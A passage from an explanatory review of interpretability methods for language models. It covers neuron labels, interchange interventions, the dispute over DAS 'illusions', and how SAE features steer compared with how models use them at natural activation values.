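On average, a neuron was active on 64 percent of the strings that fit its label (a precision of 0.64), and only 50 percent of the strings that activated it fit the label (a recall of 0.50). One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, although the sentence mentions no day of the week.

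The labels did contain some information. Their average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons. But the original scores did not predict which of these labels were accurate. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, partly because all 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely.

A small calculation shows how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. Only five of OpenAI's ten test passages for each neuron were random, and the mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of them. If 1 percent of all passages contain it, the chance of this is

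$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^5 \approx 0.05$$

so about 95 percent of the time the score would not reveal the error.

Huang and colleagues also tried predicting a concept from several neurons with a linear probe. Sixteen neurons with similar labels gave an F1 of 0.73, but sixteen random neurons gave 0.69. If almost any set of sixteen neurons encodes a concept this well, then good predictions from the labeled ones are little evidence that the model uses those in particular.

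### Swapping the labeled neurons

For the swaps, Huang and colleagues grouped neurons whose labels named the same general concept, such as numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. These four groups covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27 percent of the total. They then wrote tasks that GPT-2 XL could do and that depended on the concept, such as converting miles to kilometers, putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital.

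They ranked the neurons in three ways. One ranking used GPT-4's labels and scores, another was random, and the third used correlation, favoring neurons that were active on the relevant tokens in the test sentences (the numbers, for example) and inactive on the others. For each ranking, they swapped the top 1 percent of neurons, then the top 6 percent, and so on up to all of them, and measured interchange intervention accuracy each time.

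Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. On numbers, they did better than random ones but still far worse than neurons chosen by correlation. In the first layer, swapping the 20 percent of neurons with the highest correlation produced about 80 percent of the effect of swapping them all.

The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used activations on the test sentences themselves, while GPT-4 had written its labels from other text. A label meant to apply to all text may miss neurons that matter in one kind of sentence. Even so, these layers contained neurons that carried the concepts and affected the answers, and the labels mostly failed to identify them, so their poor performance can't be explained by a lack of such neurons.

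Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behavior on any task, though later studies of circuits have found some single neurons that do change an output. In the first layer, the sets that did change the behavior contained hundreds of neurons. In the middle and later layers, swaps changed it only when they covered several layers in a row. Individual neurons may still have mattered, because others may carry the same information, as with the two snow units. But an explanation naming one "year" neuron would give a poor idea of what the answer depended on.

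These experiments covered one model from 2019, labels from one method, and two tasks for each concept. A neuron that fails on unit conversion might still carry numbers for some other purpose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that success on even one task would be strong evidence for a label, while each failure makes the label less credible.

### Whether ordinary language is precise enough

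Some of the trouble may come from writing labels in ordinary English. Huang and colleagues point out that even "years between 2000 and 2003" is unclear, since people disagree about whether "between" includes the end points. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron is active on question marks, a reader can't tell whether the label is wrong. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items might be pizza toppings or all Italian food.

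In conversation, people can clear up unclear wording by asking the speaker what they meant, but there is no one to ask about a stored label. A restricted form of English would be clearer, but readers would need training to understand it. Huang and colleagues conclude that it may be better to write explanations in a language with exact rules, such as a programming language.

This would make labels easier to test, since everyone would agree on which inputs counted against them, but it wouldn't make them true. Mu and Andreas's logical formulas for image channels are much more exact than GPT-4's phrases, and they matched the channels poorly too.

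### How a swap along a direction can mislead

Since concepts often lie along directions that no neuron matches, researchers also swap directions. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activations on inputs A and B extend along it. Moving A's value into B gives

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{new}} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a computer finds the direction by gradient descent, adjusting $v$ until swaps along it produce the intended answers as often as possible.

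Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a swap can succeed even when the layer plays no part in the behavior. A layer with two units illustrates how. Unit 1 has an activation of 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but its output weight is 0, so later layers never receive its activation. Unit 2 has an output weight of 1, but its activation is always 0. The activations are therefore (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, and the output is 0 in both cases.

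Now take the diagonal direction, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$. The input with the concept extends $1/\sqrt{2}$ along it, and the input without the concept extends 0. Moving the first value into the second input adds $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$ to each unit:

| What is swapped into the input without the concept | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
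| Unit 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Unit 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The diagonal differs between the two inputs only because of unit 1, and it affects the output only because of unit 2. The swap lets that difference affect the output by giving unit 2 an activation it never has on real inputs. A researcher who saw only the last row might label the diagonal with the concept and say that the output depends on the concept, although in ordinary use it doesn't.

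Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The neurons in layer 8 lie between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

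Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on those neurons anyway, and also on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. They then swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the right name's lead in score over the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the model now scored the wrong name higher on average, as it should after a successful swap.

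| What was swapped | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

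The "disconnected part" corresponds to unit 1 in the example. Layer 8 has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect vanished, even though that part can't affect anything by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar test.

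They also repeated the search using a layer of neurons with random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the swap's success seems to depend on where the layer sits in the network, not on what it computes.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, accept most of the measurements but deny that they reveal an illusion (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, 2024).

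One of their objections is that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look like an illusion. They use a small network from the original paper, which copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units with activations $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Unit 3 does the copying. Swapping its activation from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of unit 3's direction, the swap raised the output only to 1.8, so unit 3 would count as an illusion by this test.

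Their result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and expect this to strengthen their objection. Rescaling instead restores the full change from 1 to 5, but it does the same for the misleading diagonal between units 1 and 2, because a network with one output number has only one direction left once the disconnected part is removed. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this toy network, with or without rescaling. It can still be informative in GPT-2, where the remaining directions span hundreds of dimensions and the two learned directions gave very different results.

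Wu and colleagues also question whether the swap in layer 8 worked at all. GPT-2 does the task correctly about 92 percent of the time, but the swap changed its answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that a large reduction in the gap can mean very little. If the model gives two names probabilities of 50.5 and 49.5 percent, a tiny shift can halve the gap without changing the answer.

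This objection is weaker for GPT-2, where the average gap was about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name. Reducing the gap by 46.7 percent lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share such a signal, so one that shifts the scores this much is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the signal is shared. When they ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, accuracy was 0 percent, but it was about 48 percent when they ran it on the layer's combined attention output.

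Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against another experiment, which tested facts. Makelov and colleagues had trained directions to make GPT-2 XL give one landmark's answer when asked about another, such as "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this shows only that some direction can force a chosen answer, and they argue that the direction would probably fail on other facts.

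The disagreement over the word is about how to describe a layer whose parts cancel out. In the two-unit example, the output can also be written as the value along the diagonal minus the value along the opposite diagonal, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Both values rise when the concept is present. Described this way, the diagonal does carry the concept to the output, but subtracting the other value always cancels its effect. Wu and colleagues see this as a fact about the network that a good method should reveal.

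Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) already considered this possibility in the longer version of the original paper, which came out before the reply. They concede that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary in a toy network, but think cancellation is the less likely explanation in GPT-2. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, whereas their argument predicts a direction like this in every layer of neurons between two communicating parts of the model. Their experiment with random weights is also evidence against a learned mechanism. In the 2024 version, Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the reply, joins as a fourth author, and they add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

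For explaining a decision, the fourth row of the two-unit table matters more than the choice of word. Swapping the whole layer leaves the output unchanged, so the layer can't be why the model treats the two inputs differently, unless another part of the network makes up for the swap. An explanation that cites a direction in that layer as a cause would mislead its readers, even if swaps along the direction work every time. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information from earlier layers has to pass through, and checking by other means how the model uses the direction. Wu and colleagues' advice to train on many examples and test on new ones is just as important.

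### Neurons, SAE features and learned directions compared

Benchmarks based on swaps let researchers compare different kinds of units on the same task. *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a thing, such as the country a city is in, from its other attributes. If a researcher swaps the activations of the "country" units from Tokyo into Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. A swap that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would fail the test. *RAVEL* compared five families of methods on Meta's Llama 2 7B, and a version of DAS trained on several goals at once did best.

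Mueller and colleagues included part of RAVEL in their own benchmark. They compared learned directions from DAS with neurons and with features from publicly available SAEs. To choose which neurons or features to swap, they trained a mask, a list of on-off settings, to give the best swap accuracy. They also tried swapping the whole vector of activations. The table gives the percentage of swaps with the predicted result, at whichever layer was best for each method:

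| Concept and model | Learned directions | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent, Gemma 2 2B | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| A city's country, Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
| A city's language, Gemma 2 2B | 70 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| A city's continent, Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| A city's country, Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| A city's language, Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
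| Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 2B | 88 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Position of the right answer, Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |

The last two rows come from multiple-choice science questions. If the right answer is third in one question and first in another, moving the activation for "third" into the other question should make the model choose that question's third option.

Learned directions scored highest in every row. SAE features were a point ahead of neurons in two rows and behind in the other six. In the questions about cities, the answer should stay the same after half the swaps, so a swap that did nothing would score about 50 percent. Scores of 56 or 57 are barely better than that. No method did well on the carried one in addition problems. The Gemma results were at chance, and the best score for Llama was 65. The models may not use a carried one, or they may represent it in a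 way that doesn't correspond to a direction.

DAS had the advantage of building its directions from the right answers, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as a target for the other methods. They call any single coordinate of a vector a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream, where there is little reason for concepts to line up with the axes. A mask can select as many of these neurons as it needs, so their good score doesn't mean that any one of them should be labeled "continent".

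The scores measure how well each kind of unit can isolate a concept when all the units are chosen using the right answers rather than labels. Someone explaining a decision usually has only labels, and Huang and colleagues found that labels could be almost useless for choosing which neurons to swap.

Evidence from other kinds of intervention suggests that SAE features have a similar problem. Researchers usually find features by how strongly their activation is associated with a behavior. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares that association with the effect of setting the feature to zero. A stronger association need not mean a larger effect, partly because a feature may be active alongside the real cause. For example, a "Lakers" feature could predict the answer "Sacramento" well because it tends to be active together with a "California" feature that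 causes the answer.

A single feature's effect can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* finds that few features push the output in one consistent direction wherever they are active. Features for fixed facts have orderly effects more often than features for context-dependent operations, but even the fact features' effects usually spread over several directions. Swapping the activation of a feature labeled "Japan" is therefore more likely to have a predictable effect than swapping that of one labeled "copy the earlier name".

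## Steering a labeled feature compared with the model's own use of it

Steering a feature far outside its natural range can affect the output through parts of the network that the feature never affects in ordinary use. A successful steering experiment therefore may not show that the model uses the feature for what its label describes, though researchers often take it as evidence of this.

Suppose the score for answering "I don't know" depends on a feature's activation $z$ as follows:

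$$\text{score} = 0.01\,z + \max(0,\; z - 60)$$

Suppose also that $z$ never exceeds 32 on ordinary questions. The feature then adds at most 0.32 to the score. If a researcher sets $z$ to 118, the feature adds 59.18, nearly all from the second term, which is always zero when the model runs undisturbed. The steering experiment would succeed, but it would be wrong to give this feature as the reason for an ordinary "I don't know".

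### The "unknown entity" feature

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to complete facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for SAE features that separated the two groups for all four types of entity. One feature was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on "20 Angry Men", a movie that doesn't exist.

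Researchers steered the chat version of the model by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream, scaled to about twice the stream's usual size. The model then declined to answer almost every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player.

Che and Li repeated the experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities. They counted a response as an abstention if the model was too unsure to give a real answer, said it couldn't answer, declined, or rejected the question's premise. Steering raised abstention from 33 to 79 percent. The original method, which searched for set phrases, would have counted 92 percent of the same steered responses as abstentions.

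They then set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the entity's name, using 400 new questions:

| Setting | Activation | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Median 4.8, maximum 31.7 | 37.0% |
| High end of the natural range | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Value reached by the published steering | 117.8 | 49.0% |

Steering with the middle value, which is about the 95th percentile of the feature's ordinary activations, raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points (95 percent interval −1.2 to 4.2). The published steering pushes the feature to nearly four times its highest ordinary activation. It adds 400 units along the feature's direction, and each unit raises the activation by about 0.28, so the total increase is about 113.

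Even the high value added only 12 points here, compared with 46 in the first experiment. The published steering also edits every token from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Natural values might therefore have a larger effect if set at several tokens at once, which this test didn't try.

A related feature is active on entities the model knows. Che and Li tested it with pairs of questions that used different names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The model was 11.2 points more accurate with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at one layer and token from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 points of that gap. Copying only the "known entity" feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The residual stream at that point contained the information that helped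 the model, but this feature did not carry it.

Steering shows that later layers respond to the feature's direction and that the model can produce the behavior when steered. Anyone who wants to control the model needs to know this. Steering can also help trace what a direction affects. When Ferrando and colleagues steered with the "unknown entity" feature, attention heads that normally retrieve facts about an entity attended less to the entity's name. But these results don't show that the feature's ordinary activations are large enough to affect the model's decisions.

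### Testing features at their natural values

Che and Li separate four claims that people often run together:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Association | The feature's activation differs between inputs with and without the behavior. |
| Control | Steering the feature changes the behavior. |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values are enough to reproduce the behavior. |
| Use | The model's own computation depends on the feature. |

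Their tests of sufficiency and use are interchange interventions, so the values they write into the model all come from real inputs. Let $c_1$ be an input that shows the behavior and $c_0$ a matched input that doesn't, and let $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ be the feature's activations on them. Write $B_{ij}$ for the average amount of the behavior on inputs $c_i$ when the feature has the value $Z_j$. The natural contrast is the difference between the unedited inputs:

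$$\Delta = B_{11} - B_{00}$$

Installation copies $Z_1$ into $c_0$, and removal copies $Z_0$ into $c_1$. Che and Li divide the effect of each swap by $\Delta$:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B_{01} - B_{00}}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B_{11} - B_{10}}{\Delta}$$

The third test, rescue, starts with an edit to an earlier part of the model that changes both the feature and the behavior. The researcher leaves that edit in place and restores only the feature. If $B_U$ is the average behavior after the earlier edit and $B_R$ is the average once the feature has its natural value again, then

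$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{B_R - B_U}{B_{11} - B_U}$$

Installing a feature tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behavior. To measure how much the model itself uses a feature, Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue effects, because either test can miss a feature that matters. When two units are duplicates, like the two snow units, removing one has no effect, but restoring one after removing both brings the behavior back. When the model needs both units, removing one disrupts the behavior, but restoring only one has no effect.

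| What was tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown entity" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| "Known entity" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 subject–verb agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The first two rows come from 148 pairs of questions. Gemma abstained on 86 of the questions about unknown entities and 45 of those about known ones, a difference of 41. Installing the "unknown entity" feature's value produced a net increase of five abstentions, or 12 percent of that difference. With so few pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from −10 to 34 percent, so the feature could account for none of the difference or as much as a third of it. These swaps changed the activation by an average of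 4.6, while steering adds 113.

A result from Ferrando and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown entity" direction, and refusals fell sharply. But their edit covered every layer and token, while Che and Li removed the feature at one layer and one token. In a separate experiment, Che and Li found that removing a direction associated with refusing instructions lowered refusals by 6 points when they removed it at a single site and by 45 points when they removed it everywhere. The "unknown entity" direction may therefore matter more across the whole model than it does at one token. Another possibility is that the weight edit also disrupted other information stored along that direction.

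Setting the refusal direction to a typical value for refused prompts, at one layer and one token, raised refusals by 29 points, so the low scores aren't simply due to an insensitive test.

### A set of features that passes and directions that pass only one test

The best result in the table is for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Earlier researchers had identified 147 SAE features that affect whether the model prefers "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The nurse" or "The nurses". Che and Li tested these features on 232 pairs of phrases with new nouns, because the original test sentences reused nouns from the sentences used to find the features.

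After a singular noun, the singular verb's score was 4.10 higher than the plural verb's. After a plural noun it was 3.21 lower, so the natural contrast was about 7.3. When Che and Li copied the singular phrase's features into the plural phrase, the singular verb led by 3.71:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{3.71 - (-3.21)}{4.10 - (-3.21)} \approx 0.95$$

Random sets with the same number of features and similar firing rates changed the difference by at most 0.65.

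An explanation that listed these features would include nearly everything that separates the singular case from the plural one. But the comparison with the entity features is uneven. The agreement set covers the outputs of all six layers of the model, including the last, from which the model computes its predictions, while each entity feature is a single unit at an intermediate layer of a much larger model. Agreement in number is also a more clear-cut contrast than familiarity with a name.

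The score also depends on how the new values enter the model. The result above comes from adding each feature's direction in the required amount. Because these directions overlap, encoding the edited activations with the SAE again doesn't return exactly the requested values. Che and Li tried a second method that made the values match almost perfectly, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. The model still preferred the intended verb in about 99 percent of pairs. Later layers use the residual stream rather than the SAE's encoding of it, so matching the feature values more closely can make the behavior match less well.

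Each known–unknown direction is the average difference between a model's activations on unknown and known entities, not an SAE feature. In Llama, the model abstained on 30 percent of questions about known entities. Setting the direction to its value for unknown entities raised this to 70 percent, close to the 75 percent for questions about unknown entities. But removing the direction on questions about unknown entities only lowered abstention to 72 percent. The direction can therefore produce abstention at its natural values, but the model barely depends on it at the point where it was removed. Other components may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate, as they often do after ablation.

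Gemma showed the reverse. Removing the direction lowered abstention on unknown entities from 58 to 41 percent, while installing it on known ones raised abstention only from 30 to 38 percent. Abstention seems to require several things, including this direction. Running only one of the two tests would lead to opposite conclusions about similar directions in the two models.

All these edits change the residual stream, where the misleading swaps that Makelov and colleagues described are less likely than in a layer of neurons. But even if an edit sets one feature to a value it takes naturally, the whole edited activation may be one the model would never produce.

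### What activation statistics leave undetermined

Che and Li show that a feature can predict and steer a behavior without doing much to produce it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen prove more generally that statistics about activations and outputs usually can't determine what an intervention will do.

Take a model whose activations have two coordinates, and suppose $x_2$ is 0 on every input anyone has observed. Two different functions fit the data equally well:

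| Activation | $F = x_1$ | $F = x_1 + 5x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), observed | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0), observed | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 0), observed | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 1), after pushing $x_2$ | 2 | 7 |

Every correlation, average or probe computed from the observed rows is the same for both functions. Yet increasing $x_2$ by 1 has no effect on the first and adds 5 to the second. A third function, $x_1 - 5x_2$, also fits the data, and the same increase subtracts 5 from it, so the data don't even determine whether the effect is positive or negative.

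The proof extends this to any number of dimensions. Let $V$ contain all the directions in which the observed activations differ, let $\zeta$ be perpendicular to $V$, and let $x_{\text{obs}}$ be one of the observed activations. Adding $\zeta \cdot (x - x_{\text{obs}})$ to the function leaves every observed output unchanged, but it changes the effect of a push $u$ by $u \cdot \zeta$. If part of $u$ lies outside $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to make this change any number.

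In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside $V$. They grouped the test prompts by task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts, so the observed differences covered at most ten directions in a space with thousands. More prompts would cover more directions but still wouldn't show what happens beyond the natural range.

Statistics can also mislead when the data do vary in the relevant direction. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first will fit the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but pushing the first coordinate does nothing. Guo and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gap between a linear probe's prediction and an intervention's first-order effect, which is the effect estimated from the gradient. It has three terms:

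- The first is the difference between the slope across many prompts and the model's average sensitivity to a small change, which matters when the response is curved.
- The second comes from activations that vary together in the data when the intervention changes only some of them.
- The third arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts. Steering adds the same amount every time, so this term is zero. For ablation it can be large, because the amount removed depends on how active the feature was.

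Researchers who have the model itself can compute gradients instead of relying on these statistics. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. When ablating a single feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, while the probes did so in 17 to 35 percent.

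The second range is below chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probes read only the last token, and many features were active only on earlier tokens, so the probes often predicted no change. Even so, a researcher who relied on the probes would have been wrong about most of these effects.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first by activation statistics hardly changed that probability. Ablating the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the right answer. An explanation that listed the highest-ranked features as reasons for the answer would have put a feature with almost no effect first. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterward as an illustration.

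Gradients predicted the effect of small pushes to a feature almost exactly, and they were still fairly accurate when the push was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half. A gradient can therefore help explain an ordinary decision even if it poorly predicts the effect of strong steering.

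### Features that read the input and features that write the output

The gap between activation and effect exists partly because features do different things. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mostly respond to words in the text, from output features, which mostly make certain words more likely. They first pass a feature's direction straight to the model's final layer, skipping the layers in between, to list the 20 tokens the feature would promote on its own. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are on this list.

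The output score measures what happens when they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". For the token on the list that ranks highest in the model's predictions, let $p$ be its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The score is the change in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, which is active on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering it moderately had no visible effect, and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

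Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the reverse is true. Features in between score low on both. An explanation that mixes layers may therefore list some labels that describe the model's input and others that describe its upcoming output, without distinguishing the two.

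The output score measures what Che and Li call control, which can differ from the model's ordinary use of a feature. The model may still use a feature that has a low score. The "primary" feature, for example, could activate later features that affect the answer, and the score wouldn't reflect this if those features promoted words that weren't on the list. A high score also doesn't prove ordinary use, because Arad and colleagues added ten times the activation of the most active feature on the prompt, which is probably far outside the natural range for most features.

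Output scores help in choosing features to steer. Keeping only features with high output scores about doubled how often the steered text contained words from the features' lists, though the score also uses those lists. AxBench is a better test, where a language model judges whether the text shows the concept, follows the instructions and reads well. Arad and colleagues report scores two to three times as high as the benchmark's original results for SAEs. The gain over their own unfiltered runs was smaller, from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

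Later work also finds that activation is a poor guide to steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using only the features most strongly associated with a behavior gives worse results than adding features with similar directions. According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all.

A failure to steer can also mean that the push was too weak. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 46 percent of the features tested in layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model needed a stronger push than any the researchers tried, compared with 2.7 percent in layer 20.

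### Labels that describe effects on the output

If a feature's effect can differ from what activates it, a label could describe both. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give a language model two other kinds of evidence for writing labels. One is a list of the tokens that a feature's direction promotes, much like the lists Arad and colleagues use. The other is the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature on random text.

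Each label was tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, another model read the label and three sets of text, one generated with this feature amplified and the other two with random features amplified. The label passed if the model picked the right set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

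Labels based on activating inputs generally did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels that combined all the evidence usually did best on both. Still, many labels failed. The output test is noisy, and labels based on tokens can't easily describe a feature that tracks something like position in a sentence.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, choosing labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23 percent, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The labels had no clear connection for the other 13 percent. One feature, for example, is active on sentences about business and competition and promotes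 words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The label "business competition" would describe the input correctly but leave out the war-related words that the feature promotes.

A label for a feature's effect may hold only at some steering strengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of Qwen3 1.7B, a small Alibaba model, that had been labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the text that activated it most. Without steering, the model disclaimed being a person in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. Steering the feature strongly upward reduced this to zero, although the label implies an increase. At half that strength, the model answered like a contemplative philosopher. Most of those answers weren't fully coherent, but the result was clearer for a similar feature in Gemma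 2 2B, where steering in the opposite direction replaced disclaimers with talk of "we".

Such switches may be unusual. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for more among the Qwen model's 50 top-ranked features and found no other coherent switch, partly because the text had already broken down at the steering strengths where its style changed. The standard checks for broken text, which look for loops and odd lengths, can miss damage from steering. In some cases they found no problems even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

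They also found that strongly suppressing three features together replaced the content words in recipes and repair instructions with placeholders, although suppressing any one of them at the same strength did not. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 samples, but in only 6 of 2,400 when they pushed equally hard in random directions. This comparison shows that the damage came from the particular directions and not just from the size of the push, which a steering experiment can't establish without such a control.

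Steering one feature usually changes more than the labeled behavior. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) finds that some side effects are predictable from a feature's direction and activations, but that the best predictor varies from model to model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that several features can each change the same behavior, with no principled way to tell which the model relies on.

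### Whether clearer features steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with clear labels are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models and scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could use its features' labels to predict when the features were active. They then measured how well each SAE's features steered the model on AxBench.

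The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, which is the share of SAE pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. The more interpretable SAE was therefore also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The relationship was strongest for SAEs with few features active at once.

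Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that, when amplified, most changed how concentrated the model's predictions were on a few tokens. This raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 for Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.14 to 0.29 for Gemma 2 9B. The correlation between interpretability and the size of the improvement was close to zero (−0.07).

They take this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant to steering for the most effective features. The second correlation doesn't quite show that, because it uses each SAE's percentage gain, and an SAE that already steered well has less room to improve. The study also compares whole SAEs, not single features, so it can't show whether a well-labeled feature steers better than a badly labeled one from the same dictionary. The first result is more informative. It shows that a good interpretability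 score is weak evidence that an SAE's features will steer well.

### Attribution methods that agree with each other

Attribution might seem to avoid the problems of both activation statistics and steering. One popular method, SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much each one changes the prediction when it joins different combinations of the others. For a linear probe with weights $w_j$, feature $j$ receives

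$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the feature's activation and $\bar{x}_j$ its average over a reference set.

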